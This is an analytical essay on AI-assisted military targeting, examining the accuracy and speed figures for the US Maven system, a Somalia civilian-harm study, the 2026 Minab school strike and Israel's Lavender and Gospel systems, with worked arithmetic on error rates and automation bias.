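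Manson told GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Her book also quotes an anonymous NGA official who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Since 5,000 is five times 1,000, the daily totals and the official's multiples may well come from the same estimate.

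The 5,000 targets the system can "process" are probably candidates that it can put through some part of the targeting process, though the public accounts don't specify which part. The figure can't be the usual number of daily strikes, because American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and more than 13,000 over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

If 20 people were on duty at all hours and did nothing but review targets, they could spend about 29 minutes checking each one at 1,000 targets a day and just under six minutes at 5,000. Army leaders have a more ambitious goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. The same 20 people would then have 72 seconds for each decision.

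A faster process can do more harm even if it stays just as accurate. If 2% of the targets were wrong, a system handling 1,000 a day would pass on 20 errors and one handling 5,000 would pass on 100. The error rate would have to fall to 0.4% to keep the number of errors at 20. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no error rates to support this.

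Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, defended the speed of AI tools in March 2026, saying they sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react. Good evidence supports his claim about how fast the tools sift data, but whether the decisions are smarter depends on how often the system is right.

### How often Maven was right

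Public accuracy figures vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after the first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), citing Manson's book, reports that the first models' accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Both accounts could be true of the same models, because new terrain brings context shift.

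Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven made correct identifications roughly 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These are the best-known figures, but developers have had two years since then to improve the models.

On those numbers, Maven may have been worse than the analysts even in good weather. If it scored 30% in poor conditions, it could have matched the analysts' 84% in good conditions only if about 44% of the test images came from poor conditions. Unlike the invented classifier described earlier, the 2024 version of Maven was not obviously worth trusting on clear days, at least when an analyst had time to look at the same picture.

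The analyst usually did not have time to study every image, which is the main argument for the software. If 1,000 images arrive and analysts can study only 100, they label 84 correctly and 16 wrongly. Maven, at 60% accuracy, labels all 1,000, with 600 right and 400 wrong. The headquarters gets about seven times as many correct labels, but 25 times as many wrong ones. The labels are very useful for deciding where to look, but a staff that sends them straight to an artillery battery also sends the 400 errors.

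The percentages also don't distinguish between missing a tank and labelling a school bus as a tank, though only the second error could lead someone to fire at the bus.

More recent claims are more encouraging but less precise. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's achievements models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. If that is true across ordinary conditions, the 60% figure is badly out of date, but NGA gives no numbers and does not name the conditions. Its director praised the programme in 2025, and the gains he cited were in the number of users and the models' response time, according to *The Maven Program*, a page by the contractor Everforth ECS. NGA has invited companies to submit vision models to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*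 (2026). That process would be a good opportunity to measure error rates by condition and report them to users.

A confidence score on the screen would not be a safe substitute for understanding the system's limits. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system, separate from Maven, was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data.

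### Switching it off and clicking "accept"

Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon programme learned some of the software's limits. They noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Many had begun as sceptics, and one had told his colleagues that the software didn't work. Probasco thinks experience turned this into justified scepticism. This is the closest example of calibrated reliance in Maven's public history, but the soldiers had the unusual advantages of repeated exercises, practice targets and engineers working beside them.

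Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later changed his mind. As possible targets appeared on his screen, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the system had flagged them. Manson also worries more broadly that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

A targeter's clicks alone don't prove automation bias. If the software was right 99 times in 100, a good targeter would accept nearly everything. A careless targeter with poor software would produce the same record. Commanders could tell the two apart by occasionally adding known false targets to practice runs and counting how many each targeter accepted.

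The military's answer is that commanders always make the final decision. But a commander will reasonably assume that an analyst who confirmed a target had grounds for doing so. If the analyst relied on the software and the commander relies on the analyst, both will have approved the target without checking it.

Even a correct detection can be dangerous. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book and on interviews by the American broadcaster NPR, identifies the people inside as farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. On Shabibi's account, the software correctly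 detected a vehicle, but someone still had to find out who was in it, and a better detector would not have helped.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In a study for the monitoring group Airwars, published in November 2026, Shabibi tried to measure Maven's effect on civilians over a whole campaign. The study compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The last row of the table is derived from the counts in Bot Mutiny.

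| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. If each strike had killed as many people on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for about 19.

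The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap that large would occur roughly one time in four.

A bigger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened that requirement, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk in each. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in President Obama's eight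 years and 219 in Trump's first four.

Maven may also have increased the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. If so, deaths per strike would reflect only part of its effect. A system could make each strike slightly safer and still leave more civilians dead by making many more strikes possible. The study can't separate this effect from that of the rule change, because both would increase the number of strikes.

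The counts are uncertain. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the collection method may have changed partway through the second period. The same archived page estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The low end of that range, which covers the whole campaign, is below the 104 deaths in the study's four years. New information or a broader choice of strikes could explain the difference, but either would affect the comparison.

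The military's own count was far lower still. As of early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from its strikes in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The Intercept (2020) found that the command's internal documents had tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. These reports are a good reason to doubt the official count, which would also be too low for any meaningful comparison.

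Above all, nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. Suppose it helped with 40 of them. If eight of those harmed civilians, the rate of civilian harm would be 20%, about the same as for the other strikes. If twelve did, the rate would be 30%, against 17% for the rest. Both cases fit the published totals. Even with a full list of the strikes that used Maven, researchers would have to check whether commanders had used it for the more difficult ones.

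The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, but it does support Shabibi's more modest conclusion that there is no evidence from Somalia that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Those who claim these benefits bear the burden of proof, since they have the records. Palantir told the study's publishers that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" and helps the military to win responsibly and precisely. Its published reply cited no casualty figures, and the article included no response from the Pentagon.

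Central Command may not have records of which targets Maven helped to identify. In February 2024 American aircraft struck targets in Iraq, and Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said publicly that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. The Defense Department later acknowledged a civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When asked about the use of AI in those strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If Central Command keeps no record of which targets came from the software, it can't work out how often the software is wrong or tell future targeters.

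## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The main American target database still listed the building as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although it had been a school for about ten years. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation say that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to detect out-of-date information like this. Palantir, which makes the software, says it was not meant to do that. If both are right, people relied on Maven without knowing one of its limits, but it remains an open question whether knowing it would have prevented the strike.

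### An unpublished investigation

By late November the Pentagon had not released its report on the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation in March and had an Air Force general from outside his command lead it. Investigators submitted their findings in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still given no cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic.

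In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would compel the report's release.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility either, although there is strong evidence that it was responsible. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, described a military finding in March that an American "targeting error" had led to the deaths. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a longer Bloomberg investigation published in September, says that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours. President Trump told Fox News in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

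Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. Some of them worked on the investigation, so they are well placed to know. But they choose what to disclose, and their organizations' interests conflict. Central Command has reason to blame the database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs, while the agency has reason to blame Central Command's haste. The history of the site is more certain, because anyone can check it against commercial satellite images.

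### The casualty figures

The most detailed count comes from the public prosecutor in Minab, who put the final toll at 156 in early April, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). That figure includes 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

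Other totals are higher. In March, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people had died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Bloomberg reported nearly 200 deaths in a June story and more than 150, including at least 123 children, in a September investigation. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays Iranian state television, reports 168 deaths, including 123 children aged 7 to 12.

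The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes a different figure to Iranian state media, 168 children and 14 teachers. Other sources give 168 as the total number of dead, which was probably mistaken for the number of children. The other counts of children range only from 120 to 123, and the sources disagree mostly about how many adults died. Iranian officials or state media supplied several of the totals.

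### From barracks to school

A satellite image from 2013 shows the school building and the Guard base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Lawyers for the families say the school opened in September 2015 and had 403 pupils and 36 staff at the time of the attack, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media. Some pupils were children of Guard officers who worked next door, while others came from local families, many of them from the Baluch minority, according to an Associated Press investigation reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

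The missiles hit what they were aimed at, so more accurate weapons would not have spared the school. The strikes also hit half a dozen other buildings in the compound, and Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, told NPR that the pattern showed "very precise targeting" (Michigan Public, 2026).

In 2019, an American analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official target database, so the analyst's remarks never reached a commander. Other people reviewed the building several times in the following years, but none of them updated the database either. Bloomberg's sources for this are unnamed, but CNN's sources also described a separate tool that picked up the changes without the findings reaching the database.

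The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Defense Intelligence Agency is supposed to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but the change is years late. In 2020, Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies. Stale records were a problem before Minab. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

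NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But the walls were up and the playground was painted by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Perhaps the image was older than reported or too coarse to show the markings, or perhaps it showed them and nobody recognised a school. A newer photograph would have fixed the first two problems but not necessarily the third.

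### A thousand targets in a day

The Guard's compound would have been what the military calls a deliberate target, one that analysts select well in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, based on interviews with former military leaders. Central Command keeps a target list built up over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Anyone who found a school on the list would have it removed. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers check the targets again and, if they see something odd, can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's experts did not know whether anyone had done so for Minab.

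Target vetting, a separate and optional step, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the attack, but whether it began formal vetting remains unclear.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists did not look at the site either. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration had built up teams to map where civilians lived and suggest ways to attack that were less dangerous to them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. The officials cited by Bloomberg blame both the cuts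 and a decision to keep the specialists out of planning. The specialists' review was never compulsory, though it had become routine.

The cuts would have mattered even if planners had invited the remaining specialist. If a basic check for schools, clinics and homes took ten minutes per target, one person working twelve hours a day would need two weeks to check 1,000 targets. American forces hit more than that in the first 24 hours. Ten people would need a day and a half to check 1,000 targets.

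According to the officials, the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which shortened the time for settling the target list. Staff had previously spent hours preparing such lists and judging how each target served the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. The Guard's navy was a high priority, and the Minab site was still under its old classification in the software, which recommended it as a target for the first day.

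The published evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. It is unclear from the accounts how much the recommendation depended on Maven's ranking and how much on the planners' own priorities. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude, the language model inside Maven, was apparently not decisive. The wrong label was older than any of this software, and a staff working with paper lists could have bombed the same building.

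### What the staff expected of Maven

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir replied that the data in the system and the task of finding flaws in the intelligence were not its responsibility. The company also said that nothing pointed to a failure of its software.

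Combining reports is a different task from checking them, but a user who watches Maven match a drone video with a radar signal might well assume that it also compares a building's label with recent photographs. If the database lists a naval facility and no connected source contradicts it, the software has no inconsistency to detect. The 2019 remarks could have set off an alert only if Maven had access to the tool that held them, and no published account reports whether it did.

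This is a clear case of automation bias in its less visible form. Users only had to take the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or system had checked the data. They did not have to accept a bad recommendation against their own judgement. An officer who knew that Maven did not look for old data would not have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the information it puts into Maven, and that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. The second point seriously weakens Palantir's defence without quite contradicting it, because the software may have worked as specified while the people who used it did not know the specification. Palantir has staff inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the system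 running, so somebody could have asked them, but the officials do not say whether anyone did.

The armed forces still have a duty to verify targets in any case. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, one at Minab and another at Lamerd that killed 22 people. The Los Angeles Times reports that the mission concluded American forces could have done more to check what the building was, and judged their failure worse than negligence. The mission's report is not binding.

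A Tehran court hearing the families' lawsuit took evidence from an AI expert, who argued that using Maven could not relieve people of their duty to verify. The American government submitted no defence, so nobody challenged the evidence. Iran says it has since begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

Admiral Cooper has said that humans keep the final authority over what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Nothing in the published accounts contradicts him, but that authority offers little protection if the person who has it believes the software has already done the checking.

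### Human error, ignored warnings or misplaced trust

Albergotti's sources, who spoke to the news site Semafor in March, blamed people rather than AI for the disaster. In their view, analysts missed changes in the satellite images, and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. A web search would have found that information. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

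The later reporting supports much of this. The error began with people and a database they had not kept up to date. But one analyst saw the changes, so the problem was partly that there was no channel for passing that knowledge on. Semafor's sources explained how the wrong label got into the system, and Bloomberg's also explained why nobody caught it before the strike, so they can both be right. However, the Semafor article appeared less than three weeks after the strike, and several of its statements describe what reviewers normally do rather than what they did before this attack. Its conclusion that AI was not to blame was premature if Central Command's staff relied on Maven to find outdated data.

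More AI would not necessarily have prevented the strike. A program that searched the web or compared new images with old ones might well have found the school, but Maven was apparently not assigned either task at the time, and the belief that it was contributed to the problem.

CNN's July report is harder to reconcile with this account. Three unnamed sources told CNN, as The New Arab relates, that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence were ignored for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, and the sources said that bypassing them contributed directly to the strike. Analysts could not update everything in time, which suggests that at least some people knew how much of the information was old.

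The two reports seem to conflict, because CNN's sources describe a system that gave warnings, while Bloomberg's describe staff who waited for warnings that never came. The summaries of CNN's report do not name the platform, but if it was separate from Maven, both accounts could be true. Suppose a target developer sees an alert that nobody has confirmed the Minab record for years, but someone senior, short of time, waives the re-check for the whole list. The record then passes into Maven with its old label and no warning. A second officer sees a Guard facility on the screen with no alert and assumes the data is sound, when the original fault is in the database itself.

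If the platform was Maven, or if the people who approved the school's record saw the alert on it, the accounts would conflict. Staff who expected Maven to flag old data would then have been right, and their mistake would have been ignoring the alert. A reader of the unpublished investigation could probably settle this quickly from the systems' logs, much as investigators used the Vincennes's tapes to correct the crew's memories in 1988.

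The accounts also involve different people. "Central Command" here covers analysts, targeters, lawyers and commanders, and a problem known to one of them is not automatically known to the others. Even if the officer who waived a check understood the risk, the officer who later received the target may not have known about the waiver.

### Would knowing Maven's limits have saved the school?

The table assumes that the unnamed officials are broadly right, and that the platform in CNN's report was separate from Maven.

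| Missed chance | Main cause | Would knowing Maven's limits have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 remarks never reached the target database | Unconnected databases | No |
| Later reviews left the old label in place | Analysts and their procedures | No |
| Staff bypassed warnings about old data | Haste | A little, if they thought Maven would catch any errors |
| The command may have skipped formal vetting | A commander's choice | Quite possibly |
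| No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | Staffing cuts and exclusion from planning | Hardly |
| Staff took Maven's silence as reassurance | A wrong belief about the software | Yes, with enough time to act on it |

Better understanding of Maven's limits had the best chance of helping at formal vetting, because a commander, unlike a targeter, could order a new check of the whole list. A commander who wrongly believes that Maven looks for outdated intelligence may see vetting as duplicated work and drop it to save time. Knowing that Maven does not do this would remove that reason for skipping it.

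The check need not have taken much staff time. If rechecking each site took 30 minutes, 1,000 sites would need 500 hours, or 42 people working one twelve-hour shift. Staff could also have started with the oldest records. If 200 of the 1,000 had gone unconfirmed for five years or more, nine people could have checked those in one shift. These times are invented, but they suggest that a large command could have staffed the work if its leaders had thought it necessary. If they had known that Maven did not test the age of its data, they would have known to begin with the oldest records.

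This may not have been enough. Several people reviewed the building after 2019 and left its label unchanged. Another reviewer might have done the same, especially if hurried or working from old pictures. The military also has too few people who are good at this work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told reporters that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

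CNN's account is the strongest reason to doubt that more training on Maven would have helped. If officers saw warnings that the intelligence was out of date and went ahead anyway, they already knew the most important fact. Training would have mattered only if they bypassed the warnings because they believed the software would catch any mistakes later. Otherwise, the remedy would have been a rule against approving any target with an open warning, or an order to strike fewer targets on the first day. Such an order would have been hard to propose to an administration that wanted an overwhelming attack.

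Current and former officials told ProPublica that the abandoned civilian-harm programme would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians in American operations generally over the past year. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg were less sure that a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about this site. Still, a specialist assigned to map the civilians around a target would have had a good chance of finding a school with a website, and would not have needed to know anything about Maven.

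Labeling the school correctly would not have removed all the danger. The school stood less than 100 yards from a real naval base, and Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, considered that closeness the main problem, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). He had no inside knowledge of the strike. Missiles aimed at the base could still have hurt children. But planners who knew about the school could have attacked at night, chosen different weapons or left the nearest buildings alone. Instead, the missiles arrived at the start of the Iranian school week, while parents were rushing to collect their children.

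The reporting suggests that a better understanding of Maven's limits might have prevented the strike, but only among people with the authority to slow the process. It would probably have made little difference to a targeter who had a few minutes per target and no power to hold up the list. If someone had entered the 2019 remarks in the right database, nobody would have needed Maven to catch the error.

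### The checks added afterwards

Palantir has since built something close to what the staff had expected. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said these checks had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a second-hand report in The Yeshiva World.

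This is a sensible improvement. Software can compare thousands of records with recent images and public maps, a task that would tire human analysts, and an automatic comparison with an ordinary online map might have caught the error at Minab. But "some anomalies" could mean three out of four or three out of a hundred. Nobody has published how many bad targets the new check misses or how many valid ones it wrongly flags.

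The change could also encourage the earlier mistake of relying too much on the software. Suppose that 10 targets in 1,000 are wrong and that careful reviewers, working alone, catch 80% of them, so two get through. If a new automatic check catches 70% first, three are left for the reviewers. If the reviewers stay as careful as before, 0.6 wrong targets get through on average. If they relax because the software has already checked the targets, and catch only 20%, 2.4 get through, slightly more than without the software.

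On these invented figures, the check improves safety only if reviewers still catch at least a third of the errors it misses. That may be hard, because the remaining errors could be ones that people also tend to miss. For instance, if the reviewers and the software rely on the same unconnected databases, both will miss a note like the one from 2019.

Practice runs with planted false targets would expose careless targeters. They could also measure this effect if Central Command recorded which errors the software flagged and which ones the reviewers caught afterward. The staff would then know how far they could rely on an absence of warnings. Before Minab, some of them had assumed they could rely on it heavily, though by Palantir's account they could not rely on it at all.

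## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems

Israeli intelligence officers reportedly knew that a system called Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, and still used its list to decide whom to bomb in Gaza. The Israeli military denies that Lavender was used this way. At Minab, by contrast, some American staff reportedly relied on Maven because they did not know what it left unchecked. If the Israeli officers' accounts are accurate, telling users about a system's errors does not necessarily make them careful, because their superiors may have decided that the errors are acceptable.

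### Buildings and people

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledge having two systems, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender. Gospel deals with physical objects such as buildings. According to IDF (2024), an official account updated in October 2026, it combines data from many sources and suggests which objects an analyst should examine for links to an armed group. The IDF first used Gospel in operations in 2021.

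A Washington Post investigation from late 2024, which the NZ Herald republished, reported that Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms. One searches satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the machine produced 100 a day. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military used up its prepared list of targets and turned to Gospel for more. On 2 November it announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

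+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers had trained it on data about known members to look for the same characteristics in everyone else. The Post's sources said that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones could raise a person's score. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when someone on the list entered his home, where the air force could bomb him, often with his family inside.

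### Choosing the threshold

Someone must decide how high a score has to be before it becomes a recommendation. This is a command decision, because a lower threshold finds more militants but also produces more mistakes. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said of such a system, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, his colleagues attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors kept shouting for more.

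In a hypothetical population, 10,000 people score 90 or more, and 5% of them are not militants. Another 10,000 score in the 80s, and 15% of them are not militants. A further 20,000 score in the 70s, and half of them are not militants.

| Threshold | People on the list | Wrong names | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 12,000 | 30% |

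Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 doubles the length of the list but produces six times as many errors. Staff who tested the list at 80 and then lowered the threshold to 70 might keep quoting a 10% error rate when the true rate was 30%.

Lavender's reported accuracy test took place about two weeks into the war, and B. said the number of people on the list "changed all the time" depending on where the army set the threshold. Unless someone repeated the test each time the threshold changed, the officers did not know the error rate they were accepting.

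The error rate also depends on what counts as a militant. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the training data included civil defence workers and other employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. This made the system more likely to pick out people who communicated like civilians. The test reportedly measured "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its armed wing. If the checkers counted civil defence workers as correct identifications, more than 10% of the people on the list were not fighters.

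### The allegations and the denial

According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found 90% of them correct. The army then approved the use of the whole list, and officers no longer had to look at the intelligence behind each name. To verify a junior suspect's identity, they only had to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Officers could catch the error this way if a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to his brother or son, which B. said was the most common kind of mistake. Two of the sources said the army also allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

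The IDF rejected this account. In a statement published in full by The Guardian (*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024), it said it used no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require an analyst to examine every target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike, and that neither Lavender nor Gospel may be the sole basis for a target.

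Much of the IDF's denial concerns the rules, while the officers described what people did, so both accounts could be accurate if staff broke the rules. But the accounts do conflict over whether Lavender makes predictions, and the evidence on that point is against the IDF. One of its colonels lectured about a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, although the quoted remarks do not name Lavender. Three people also described Lavender's scores to the Post.

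*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts of Lavender. According to the summary in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), the article says the military may have intended Lavender to store intelligence on persons of interest but used it in practice as a "validation tool". That would explain why a spokesman called it a database while officers treated its output as an order.

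### What a 10% error rate means

The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. At an error rate of 10%, 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake. The test leaves that number uncertain. If the checkers looked at 300 names and found 270 correct, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people. Nobody has published how many of the marked people the air force attacked, so these figures count people at risk, not deaths.

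The average error rate is also a poor guide to the chance of a mistake about any one person, just as the vehicle classifier's average hid its trouble with snow. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people on the list, 800 have had the same phone for years and 200 have phones that recently changed hands. If 20 people in the first group and 80 in the second are listed by mistake, the overall error rate is 10%, but it is 2.5% for the first group and 40% for the second. An analyst with 100 hours could spend half an hour on each person in the second group, where 80 of the 100 mistakes are. One of the sources said that people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the war, so the riskier group may well have been large.

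Lavender's error rate also doesn't count the other people killed in the house. If 1,000 strikes each killed the man on the list and five civilians, the 900 correct strikes would kill 4,500 civilians. The 100 mistaken strikes would kill 600, including the 100 wrongly listed men. A perfect list that spared those 100 homes would prevent only about 12% of the 5,100 civilian deaths. The rest would result from the decisions to attack people at home and to accept civilian deaths in each strike.

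### Seconds, minutes or hours

The Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, reported longer checks than B. did. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the early days of the war, and they took between three minutes and five hours to check a target. Before the war, they needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but the military reduced this to one when the war began. A person familiar with the work thought that was reasonable in wartime, but added, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work." A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions at all.

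Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's report in a footnote to their 2026 paper. They conclude that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Their first conclusion goes too far, because the Post also heard that soldiers sometimes had to confirm only that the target was male, which could easily be done in 20 seconds. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week.

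Their second conclusion is better supported, and +972's sources describe much the same thing. One of them said there was no "zero-error" policy and that "mistakes were treated statistically". B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, even 90 would take only half an hour. He may have had other duties, but a shortage of time doesn't obviously explain such a brief check, and the army apparently saw no need for a longer one.

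According to the Post, reports to senior commanders also did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, which suggests that some commanders did not know what they were relying on. A former official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew the source.

Another tool estimated the share of civilians still in an area by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby mast by the usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the screen showed green and a commander could consider a strike. Suppose 400 of 1,000 residents have stayed, and half of them are children without phones. The software would count 200 people and show green at 20%, although the true figure would be 40%. A soldier who had to use the method told the Post he was stunned by how crude it was.

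The IDF told the Post that, if anything, its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate.

### What outsiders can confirm

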